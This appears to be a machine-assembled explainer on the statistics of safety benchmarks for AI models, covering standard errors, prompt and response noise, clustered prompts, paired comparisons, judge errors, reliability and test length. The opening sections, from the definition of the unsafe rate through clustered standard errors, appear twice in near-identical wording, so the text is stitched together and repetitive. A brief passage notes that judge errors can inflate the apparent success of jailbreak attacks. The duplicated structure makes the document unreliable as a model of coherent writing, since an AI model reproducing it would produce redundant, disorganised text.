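# Telling AI models and labs apart on safety benchmarks despite statistical noise

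## What a safety score measures and where its noise comes from

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI model gives harmful responses. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, many of them requests for something dangerous or illegal, and a judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a written rule or another AI model. The model's unsafe rate is the share of its responses labeled unsafe, so lower is better. People use these rates to compare models and the labs that build them. But a test has a limited number of prompts, so two equally safe models will usually get different scores, and a table of twenty equally safe models will still have a best and a worst. To tell models apart, evaluators therefore first need to work out how much difference luck alone would produce.

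*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, which the industry association MLCommons developed for general-purpose chatbots. Its prompts cover 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy, and specialised advice on health or elections. Each test conversation is one prompt and one response. A group of language models fine-tuned for the job labels the responses, and people check a small percentage of the labels. Calculating the final rate also involves choices. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, divides the number of unsafe responses by the total of safe and unsafe ones, leaving out disputed responses, and counts three empty responses as safe refusals.

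The unsafe rate is an exact record of the test results but only an estimate of the model's behavior, for two reasons. First, the prompts stand in for a much larger set that the benchmark could equally well have used. Second, chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The true rate, which cannot be observed directly, is the unsafe rate the model would show, with the same judge, over all such prompts and repeated responses to each.

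*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this view of a test for language models, and the error-bar formulas below follow that article. It treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. That is a generous assumption, since people write benchmark prompts by hand and nobody has a list of the population. It is still the right assumption for anyone who wants to use the score to draw conclusions about prompts outside the test. Sometimes only the listed prompts matter, for instance when a developer has promised to fix those particular failures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the wider population of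 similar questions.

### The standard error

Score each response 1 if the judge labels it unsafe and 0 if safe, and call the true rate $p$. The average score is then $p$. Since $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$, the average of the squared scores is $p$ as well, so the variance of a single score is $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true rate that chance alone produces:

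$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The evaluator does not know $p$, so they substitute the measured rate. The measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% confidence interval. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

Suppose 20 models take a safety test, each answering its own fresh set of 400 prompts once. The average unsafe rate is 10%, and the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of a typical score is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/400}=0.015$, or 1.5 points. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% should give 40 unsafe responses, give or take 6, so anything from about 28 to 52 (7% to 13%) would be unremarkable. If all 20 models had the same true rate, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The observed 2.5 is larger, which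 suggests some real differences between the models. The test's reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from such differences.

Statisticians dealt with this problem decades before there were chatbots to test. Health services compared hospitals by death rates and doctors by patient outcomes, and education authorities compared schools by exam results. A surgeon with 400 operations and a complication rate of 10% has the same 1.5-point standard error as the models above, and a small school can rank first or last because of chance differences in one year's pupils. The methods for separating quality from luck in a large group of noisy scores come from that work, and they also apply to AI models, with prompts in place of patients and pupils. Evaluators of AI models have an advantage because they can give two models the same prompts repeatedly, whereas two surgeons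 never perform the same operation on the same patient.

Evaluators have been slow to adopt the statistical tools that already exist for language-model tests. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of these tools, calls their adoption "uneven".

### Prompt noise and response noise

The 1.5 points have two sources. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives an unsafe response to prompt $i$. Over the population of prompts the $q_i$ average out to $p$, and the variance of a single score splits exactly into two parts:

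$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(q_i)+\mathrm{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]$$

The first part is prompt noise: some prompts are more likely than others to bring an unsafe response, and a different draw would have contained more or fewer of them. The second is response noise, the randomness of a single answer to a given prompt. With one response per prompt only the total matters, and the formula above already has it right. The split becomes important once the evaluator collects $K$ responses per prompt and averages them, because the variance of the unsafe rate is then

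$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_i)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]}{K}\right)$$

and repetition shrinks only the second term. Three models with the same 10% rate on 400 prompts show how much can hang on this:

| How the failures fall | Standard error, 1 response per prompt | Standard error, 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Half the variance lies between prompts, half within | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
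| One prompt in ten always fails, the rest never do | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

In the last row, the extra 3,600 responses are a waste of money. They also invite a mistake that Miller warns against. An evaluator who treats the 4,000 responses as 4,000 independent draws will report a standard error of 0.5 points in all three cases. The evaluator can avoid this by first averaging the responses to each prompt, then computing the standard error from the 400 averages.

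Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at low temperature. The model behaves differently at a lower temperature, so the evaluator may get a precise estimate of the wrong rate. The noise can also move from the responses to the prompts, where asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't reduce it. In Miller's example, a true-or-false test where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

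### Prompts that come in groups

The formula assumes that each prompt is an independent draw, but benchmarks often include groups of similar prompts, such as one harmful request in ten wordings. A model that refuses the first wording will probably refuse most of the others, so the tenth adds little information.

The remedy is the clustered standard error, which Miller takes from the social sciences. With $s_{i,c}$ the score on prompt $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ the overall average,

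$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each group of questions before squaring. If some deviations are positive and others negative, they cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a model passes or fails a whole group together, the deviations add up, making the clustered error larger. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic's models on three capability tests. On DROP, where many questions share one passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test with fewer questions per passage.

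Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much noise is added to a test score when problems share templates. The test always had 100 school maths problems, but they came from progressively fewer templates. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates of ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed nearly the same width, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

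A rule from survey sampling predicts the loss. With $m$ prompts per group and a correlation $\rho$ between scores in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. The correlation was about 0.74 for Qiu's maths templates and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. If the 400 prompts in the example above were 40 requests in ten wordings each, the standard error would be about 1.7 points at the lower correlation and 4.2 at the higher. At the higher correlation, the 400 prompts would be worth about 52 independent ones. Rewordings of one request look much more like variants of a template than like tasks from one repository, so I expect safety tests built from rewordings to have a correlation closer to the higher value.

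## What a safety score measures and where its noise comes from

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI model gives harmful responses. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, many of which request something dangerous or illegal. A judge, which can be a person, a written rule or another AI model, then labels each response safe or unsafe. The model's unsafe rate is the share of its responses labeled unsafe, so lower is better. People use these rates to compare models and the labs that build them. But a test has a limited number of prompts, so two equally safe models will usually get different scores, and a table of twenty equally safe models will still have a best and a worst. To tell models apart, an evaluator therefore first has to work out how much difference luck alone would produce.

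*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark that the industry association MLCommons developed for general-purpose chatbots. Its prompts cover 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy, and specialised advice on health or elections. Each test consists of one prompt and one response. A group of language models fine-tuned for the job labels the responses, and people check a small percentage of the labels. Calculating a score from such labels also involves choices. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, calculates the rate by dividing the number of unsafe responses by the total number of safe and unsafe ones, excluding disputed responses. It also counts three empty responses as safe refusals.

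The unsafe rate is an exact record of what happened on the test, but only an estimate of the model's true rate. The true rate, which nobody can observe directly, is the unsafe rate the model would show, with the same judge, over all the prompts the benchmark could just as well have included and over repeated responses to each. The measured rate can differ from it because the test uses only some of those prompts, and because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next.

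Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalized this view of a test for language models, and the error-bar formulas below follow that article. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption is generous, since people write benchmark prompts by hand and nobody has a list of the population to draw from, but it is needed to generalize from the score to prompts outside the test. Sometimes only the listed prompts matter, for instance when a developer has promised to fix those particular failures. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (on the wider population of similar questions).

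### The standard error

Score each response 1 if the judge labels it unsafe and 0 if safe, and call the true rate $p$. The average score is then $p$. Since $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$, the average of the squared scores is $p$ as well, so the variance of a single score is $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true rate that chance alone produces:

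$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The evaluator does not know $p$, so they use the measured rate instead. The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

Suppose that 20 models each answer 400 unrelated safety prompts once, with a new set of prompts for each model. The average unsafe rate is 10%, and the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of a typical score is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/400}=0.015$, or 1.5 points. A model with a true rate of 10% should therefore give 40 unsafe responses, give or take 6, and anything from about 28 to 52 (7% to 13%) would be unremarkable. If all 20 models had this true rate, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.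 The observed standard deviation of 2.5 points is larger, which suggests that some of the differences between models are real. The test's reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences.

Statisticians dealt with this problem decades before there were chatbots to test, when health services compared hospitals by death rates and doctors by patient outcomes, and education authorities compared schools by exam results. A surgeon's complication rate of 10% over 400 operations has the same 1.5-point standard error as the scores of the models above, and a small school can rank first or last because of chance differences in one year's pupils. The methods for separating quality from luck in a large group of noisy scores come from that work, and they also apply to AI models, with prompts in place of patients and pupils. Comparing models is easier in one respect,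 because two models can answer the same prompts repeatedly, while two surgeons can't perform the same operation on the same patient.

Evaluators of language models have been slow to adopt the statistical tools that already exist for their tests. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of these tools, calls their adoption "uneven".

### Prompt noise and response noise

The 1.5 points have two sources. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives an unsafe response to prompt $i$. Over the population of prompts the $q_i$ average out to $p$, and the variance of a single score splits exactly into two parts:

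$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(q_i)+\mathrm{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]$$

The first part is prompt noise: some prompts are more likely than others to bring an unsafe response, and a different draw would have contained more or fewer of them. The second is response noise, the randomness of a single answer to a given prompt. With one response per prompt only the total matters, and the standard error above already has it right. The split becomes important once the evaluator collects $K$ responses per prompt and averages them, because the variance of the unsafe rate is then

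$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_i)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]}{K}\right)$$

and repetition shrinks only the response noise. Three models with the same 10% rate on 400 prompts show how much can hang on this:

| How the failures fall | Standard error, 1 response per prompt | Standard error, 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Half the variance lies between prompts, half within | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
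| One prompt in ten always fails, the rest never do | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

For a model that always fails on the same tenth of the prompts, the extra 3,600 responses waste money. Miller warns against treating all 4,000 responses as independent draws, which would give a standard error of 0.5 points for all three models. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by first averaging the responses to each prompt, then computing the standard error from the 400 averages.

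Evaluators can also reduce randomness in a model's responses by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at low temperature. A model can behave differently at a lower temperature, so the evaluator may get a precise estimate of the wrong rate. Lowering the temperature can also increase the variance between prompts, which repeating each prompt does not reduce. In Miller's example, a true-or-false test where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

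### Prompts that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that each prompt is an independent draw. But benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, such as one harmful request in ten wordings. A model that refuses the first wording will probably refuse most of the others, so the tenth adds little information.

The remedy is the clustered standard error, which Miller takes from the social sciences. With $s_{i,c}$ the score on prompt $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ the overall average,

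$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The formula sums the deviations within each group before squaring them. Deviations in different directions cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if a whole group passes or fails together, the deviations add up and the result is larger. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three capability tests. On DROP, where many questions share one passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

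Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how a score's noise grows when school maths problems share templates. The test always had 100 problems, while the number of templates behind them fell. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates of ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed nearly the same width, so the share of intervals containing the right value fell from 99% to 51%.

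Under a rule from survey sampling, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$ when each group has $m$ prompts and scores in the same group have correlation $\rho$. Qiu's maths templates had a $\rho$ of about 0.74, while programming tasks from the same code repository had about 0.04. If the 400 prompts in the example were 40 requests in ten wordings each, the standard error would be about 1.7 points at the lower correlation and 4.2 at the higher. At the higher correlation, the 400 prompts would give only as much precision as about 52 independent ones. Rewordings of one request look much more like variants of a template than like tasks from one repository, so safety tests that use rewordings probably have a correlation closer to the higher value.

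Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups to be accurate. When Qiu resampled whole templates, a method similar to the clustered formula, the 95% intervals for ten templates contained the true value only 85% of the time. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions and widening the ordinary interval to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

### Two models on the same prompts

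When two models are compared, both scores are noisy. If each model is tested on its own set of prompts, the variances add, and $SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. For two models near 10% in the example, this is 2.1 points, so a 95% interval for the gap excludes zero only if the gap exceeds about 4.2 points. The gap between a model at 8% and a model at 12% is slightly too small.

If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other prompt by prompt and compute the standard error of the differences. Prompts that trip up both models, or neither, then drop out. With $r$ for the correlation between the two models' scores,

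$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If the two models' results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.1 points to 1.5, which is small enough to distinguish 8% from 12%. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting a 3-point difference near 10% four times out of five takes about 1,570 prompts per model if each model gets different prompts, and half that if they share them. For the shared-prompt comparison, the evaluator needs the label for every prompt, and a published table of averages doesn't include those labels.

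*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) has the most thorough measurements of response noise and prompt noise on real tests. Wang, a researcher at Meta, applied the paired analysis to every pair of models, using millions of question-level results from many tests. Where a test had several responses per question (about 1,000 on the maths test MATH500), Wang could separate the two noises.

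The total noise in a comparison of two models is predictable. On tests that mark answers right or wrong, the variance of the difference between two models was close to $p(1-p)$, as it would be if their results had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of a paired difference is therefore about the same as that of one model alone. In paired comparisons, response noise usually exceeds prompt noise. It was about twice as large on MATH500, and about six times as large between training runs from one starting checkpoint on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated responses can therefore reduce the noise a great deal. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% need a gap of about 12 points to be distinguishable without either technique, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

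Wang's explanation is that current models find the same questions hard because they learn from similar data by similar methods. Pairing cancels most of the prompt noise, and the rest is mainly response noise, which averaging repeated responses can reduce. Pairing doesn't help with the 20 models in the example because their prompts differ, so they have no shared prompt noise to cancel. Wang's results also support Miller's warning about temperature. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, most of the noise came from responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from prompts at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

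All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, with no correction for clustering. It is unclear how far the split applies to unsafe rates. A model that always refuses certain requests has no response noise on them, and models from labs with different refusal policies could have failures that overlap less.

### Small tests

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve around the true rate. This normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is inaccurate when a test has few prompts. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often the intervals contained them. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The interval can also extend below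 0%, and its width is zero when every response gets the same label, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws repeated samples from the test's own results, failed in much the same way.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The ordinary interval computes the standard error from the measured rate $\hat p$. Wilson's collects every possible true rate $p$ that lies within $z$ of its own standard errors from $\hat p$, that is, every $p$ with $(\hat p-p)^2\le z^2p(1-p)/n$. Solving that quadratic gives

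$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95%. For 40 unsafe responses out of 400 it hardly matters: 7.4% to 13.3%, against 7.1% to 12.9% from the ordinary formula. But benchmarks usually report each hazard category too. Divide the 400 prompts into ten categories, and suppose that a model gives 2 unsafe responses to the 40 prompts in one of them. The ordinary interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, and Wilson's from 1.4% to 16.5%. Wang regards the error at 100 questions as significant only in the tails, which is fair for capability scores near 50%. Unsafe rates mostly sit near zero, where the approximation is at its worst, and a count of exactly zero needs separate treatment.

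### Errors of the judge

Everything so far shrinks as the test grows. A judge that leans one way is different, because the true rate contains the lean. Suppose that a share $u$ of a model's responses really is unsafe, that the judge flags a share $s$ of the unsafe responses (its recall), and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). The true rate on the benchmark is then

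$$p=su+f(1-u)$$

and more prompts only bring the measured rate closer to this $p$, never to $u$.

A judge's error rates can be large, and they can make models harder to tell apart even when they are the same for every model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards, reports that its judge passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held for every model, one with 10% of its responses really unsafe would score 42.5%, and one with 5% would score 40.2%. Both scores are far too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 5 points to 2.3. With 400 separate prompts for each model, the judge's errors also raise the standard error of each score from at most 1.5 points to about 2.5, so the gap drops from 2.7 standard errors to 0.7.

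AI judges also lean toward false alarms in settings other than disguised prompts, which are unusually hard to judge. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, people checked 500 responses without seeing the AI judge's labels. The judge had flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 responses that the people considered safe, and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. The paper attributes the false alarms to responses that touch on a dangerous topic without containing anything dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of AI judges against 6,442 human-verified samples, also found that judge failures inflate the reported success rates of attacks, and that some apparent gains by attackers may come from fooling the judge.

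With a human-labelled sample, an evaluator can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve the equation for $u$. This works if the judge makes the same errors on every model. The MLCommons benchmark relies on a weaker version of this assumption. It grades each system against a fixed reference system under the same judge, so that common errors partly cancel, but MLCommons acknowledges that the errors may vary between systems, attacks and hazards. When they vary between systems, a gap between two models' scores can come from the judge's errors, and changing the judge can change the rankings.

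## Estimating how much of the spread between models is real

The scores of the 20 models in the example have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and luck alone would produce about 1.5. From these two numbers an evaluator can estimate how far apart the true rates are, and how much of the table reflects those differences. The second quantity is the test's reliability:

$$R=\frac{\text{between-model variance}}{\text{between-model variance}+\text{noise variance}}$$

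The between-model variance is the variance of the models' true rates. The noise variance is the extra variance in their scores from using a limited number of prompts and responses. R is 0 if all the differences between scores are due to chance, and 1 if none are.

### Subtracting the noise

A measured rate is a true rate plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true rates, the two variances add up, so the scores are more spread out than the true rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, reverses this by subtraction. The chapter works with estimates of ability, but the same steps apply to unsafe rates:

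1. Compute the variance of the observed scores across the models.
2. Square each model's standard error and take the average.
3. Subtract that average from the observed variance, which leaves an estimate of the between-model variance.
4. Divide the result by the observed variance to get R.

In the example, the observed variance is $2.5^2=6.25$ squared points and the average squared standard error is $1.5^2=2.25$. The difference is 4.0, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, and R is $4.0/6.25=0.64$. Subtracting 1.5 from 2.5 without squaring would wrongly give 1.0 point. If the true rates follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the models have a true rate between 8% and 12%.

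R is also the squared correlation between the measured and true rates, so here that correlation is 0.8. R itself, 0.64, is the correlation to expect between these 20 scores and a second set from 400 fresh prompts per model. An evaluator who has the label for every prompt can check this without a second test by randomly splitting each model's prompts in half and correlating the two sets of scores. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability R of the full test is $2r/(1+r)$. In the example, $r$ should be about 0.47.

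John Adams's 2009 RAND tutorial for organizations that score doctors, *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, calculates reliability differently. It assumes that the true pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimates the parameters from each doctor's counts of passes and failures. Applied to models with $n$ prompts each, this method gives an R of $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$. A beta distribution with the example's mean of 10% and standard deviation of 2 points has $\alpha+\beta=224$, so R is $400/624=0.64$ again. R would be 0.5 when $n=\alpha+\beta$, which here means 224 prompts. Adams checked the method on 1,000 simulated doctors with ten patients each. Their average theoretical reliability was 0.51, and the squared correlation between their measured and true rates was 0.47.

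Models sometimes answer different numbers of prompts, just as doctors have different numbers of patients, so each score has its own reliability. If one model in the example had answered only 100 prompts, its standard error would be 3 points and its R would be $4/(4+9)=0.31$. With 1,600 prompts, its R would be 0.88.

### When all models answer the same prompts

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompts, so errors shared by all the models cancel when their scores are compared. These errors add nothing to the variance between the models' scores, but the binomial standard error includes them, so subtracting the full 2.25 removes too much.

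Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.4. Then 40% of the error variance is shared, and only $2.25\times(1-0.4)=1.35$ contributes to the spread. If the observed standard deviation is again 2.5 points, the between-model variance is $6.25-1.35=4.9$ and R is 0.78. Wang's comparisons of models on tests of correctness imply a correlation closer to 0.5, which would make R 0.82.

Evaluators can estimate the right amount of noise from the labels themselves. Let $x_{mi}$ be 1 if model $m$ gave an unsafe response to prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, with $M$ models and $n$ prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's analysis of variance gives

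$$\text{noise variance}=\frac{\sum_{m,i}\left(x_{mi}-\bar x_m-\bar x_i+\bar x\right)^2}{n\,(M-1)(n-1)}$$

where $\bar x_m$ is the model's average, $\bar x_i$ the prompt's average across models, and $\bar x$ the overall average. The formula takes out of each label what the model's general safety and the prompt's general difficulty explain, and keeps what is peculiar to that model on that prompt. Subtracting the result from the observed variance and dividing gives an R identical to Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that most statistics packages can compute.

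### Negative estimates and small groups

Suppose the 20 scores, on separate prompts, had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. The subtraction would give $1.96-2.25=-0.29$. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to report zero for both the between-model variance and R. Negative estimates are common when models are close. If all 20 true rates were equal, the estimate would be negative slightly more than half the time.

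Models may still differ in safety when the estimate is zero. With 20 models, an observed standard deviation of 1.4 points is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true one of up to about 1.4 points. The evaluator should report that upper limit next to the zero. The evaluator should also check a strongly negative estimate, which usually means that the standard errors are too large. This most likely happened because the evaluator tested the models on the same prompts but still used the binomial formula.

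Positive estimates are uncertain too. If true rates and errors both follow bell curves, $M-1$ times the observed variance, divided by its expected value, follows a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. That gives these 95% intervals for R when the observed standard deviation is 2.5 points and the noise 1.5:

| Number of models | Estimate of R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0 to 0.96 |
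| 20 | 0.64 | 0.38 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.73 |

The intervals treat the models as a sample from a wider population. If only the 20 tested models matter, the interval is somewhat narrower. With 20 models, the evaluator can be confident that R is above zero, because a spread this large would arise less than once in 10,000 tables if all the true rates were equal. With five models, the evaluator cannot be confident that R is above zero.

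Anand (2026) ran into this problem in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of chatbot benchmarks that use AI judges. Even with 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), the interval for the between-system variance was wider than the estimate itself. The interval for the smallest detectable gap between two systems was only about 7% either way, because that gap depends only on the noise, which was estimated from tens of thousands of judgments. Anand therefore treats the detectable gap as the main result and gives reliability only as a range. Safety evaluators could do the same. In the example, the detectable gap between two models is about 4.2 points and barely depends on which other models are in the table.

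### Reliability belongs to a test and a group of models together

A benchmark's reliability depends on which models are compared, as well as on the prompts. Adams gives a similar warning about medical measures, since the same set has one reliability across the whole United States and another within a single city, where doctors may differ less. In the example, if an evaluator drops the safest and least safe models, and the true rates of the rest have a standard deviation of 1 point, R falls from 0.64 to $1/(1+2.25)=0.31$, even though the prompts and standard errors haven't changed.

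Small error bars therefore aren't enough to tell models apart. A test with 10,000 prompts per model would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points at an unsafe rate of 10%. But if the models' true rates had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, R would again be 0.31.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in capability tests. They took existing small language models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked how often a benchmark's ranking of these models predicted the ranking of larger models trained on the same collections. A benchmark's success rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of the spread of scores to the noise, but neither the spread nor the noise predicted it well alone. They measured noise as the fluctuation of a model's score near the end of training, so their ratio is related to R but not identical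 to it.

A single R can also hide large differences within the group. Strong models on an easy test are the hardest to tell apart, and they are often the ones that people most want to compare. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this with conditional reliability, which is the reliability at a particular level of ability. The calculation uses log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, a scale on which going from 10% to 5% is about as big a step as going from 1% to 0.5%. For a model of ability $\theta$,

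$$R(\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1/I(\theta)},\qquad I(\theta)=\sum_i P_i(\theta)\,\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of abilities and $P_i(\theta)$ is the probability that the model handles prompt $i$ safely. (The chapter writes $1-1/(I(\theta)\sigma^2)$, which is nearly the same when reliability is high.) The sum $I(\theta)$ is the test information. A prompt adds most to it when the model fails half the time, and almost nothing when the model practically never fails.

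With 400 equally hard prompts, the information at an average of 10% is 36. A true standard deviation of 2 percentage points around that average is about 0.22 in log odds, so R is again 0.64. If the models improve until they average 1%, with the same spread in log odds, the information drops to 4 and R drops to 0.16. R falls because the true spread shrinks from 2.0 to 0.2 percentage points, while the standard error shrinks only from 1.5 to 0.5.

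Adams's tables seem to contradict this, since the reliability of a simulated doctor's score rises from 0.48 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.72 at 90%. Reliability rises because Adams keeps the spread between doctors fixed in percentage points while the noise falls. For models that have nearly stopped failing, a shrinking spread is more realistic, because unsafe rates can't go below zero. Adams makes the same point about "topped out" measures, on which nearly every doctor passes.

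Different ability estimates for two models aren't evidence that a second test would repeat the difference. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) found that 67 of 77 models handled more than 95% of the prompts in the Anthropic Red Team set safely. It fitted a statistical model of ability to the results, which spread these 67 models over nearly five units, and it presents this spread as a finer ranking of the safest models. It may be one, but a model scoring 99.9% on the set's 1,000 prompts gave only about one unsafe response, and the Wilson interval for its unsafe rate runs from 0.02% to 0.56%, a thirtyfold range.

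Very mixed groups of models are at the other extreme. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. The 134 models with a valid score on every prompt form 8,911 pairs, and tests of just 40 prompts could separate 99.5% of these pairs on at least one benchmark.

Forty random prompts per model would do badly in the 20-model example, giving a noise variance of 22.5 and an R of only 0.15. The models in the study were much more varied. The full list runs from a Llama model with one billion parameters to systems with about a trillion, and includes both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 mini. If a group's true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, 40 prompts are enough for an R of 0.93. Of the 41 pairs that the study's short tests couldn't separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer,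 which fits this explanation.

The criterion was also easy to meet, because each pair had eight chances to differ. If each of eight independent comparisons had a 5% false-alarm rate, 34% of identical pairs would count as separated. The benchmarks also measure several different things, including truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests, so two separated models may not differ in how often they give harmful responses. The 99.5% figure therefore doesn't show how well 40 prompts would separate the leading labs' latest models. Anand's results suggest that 40 prompts would do much worse at this. Across the full groups of systems, true differences accounted for about 4% to 19% of the variance in single scores, depending on the set of questions. Among ten current frontier models, the share fell to 1.9% to 4.2% on three of the four sets.

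### How many prompts a test needs

If a test has reliability R, a test $k$ times as long with prompts of the same kind has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It follows from the definition of R, since the noise variance falls to $1/k$ of its size while the between-model variance stays the same. Solving for $k$ gives the length needed for a target reliability $R^*$:

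$$k=\frac{R^*(1-R)}{R(1-R^*)}$$

Raising R from 0.64 to 0.9 in the example requires $k=5.06$, or about 2,025 prompts per model. The next table gives the number of prompts required for other targets, and the reduction if the models share their prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both columns assume the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Target reliability | Prompts per model, separate sets | Prompts per model, shared set |
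|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 525 | 315 |
| 0.8 | 900 | 540 |
| 0.9 | 2,025 | 1,215 |
| 0.95 | 4,275 | 2,565 |

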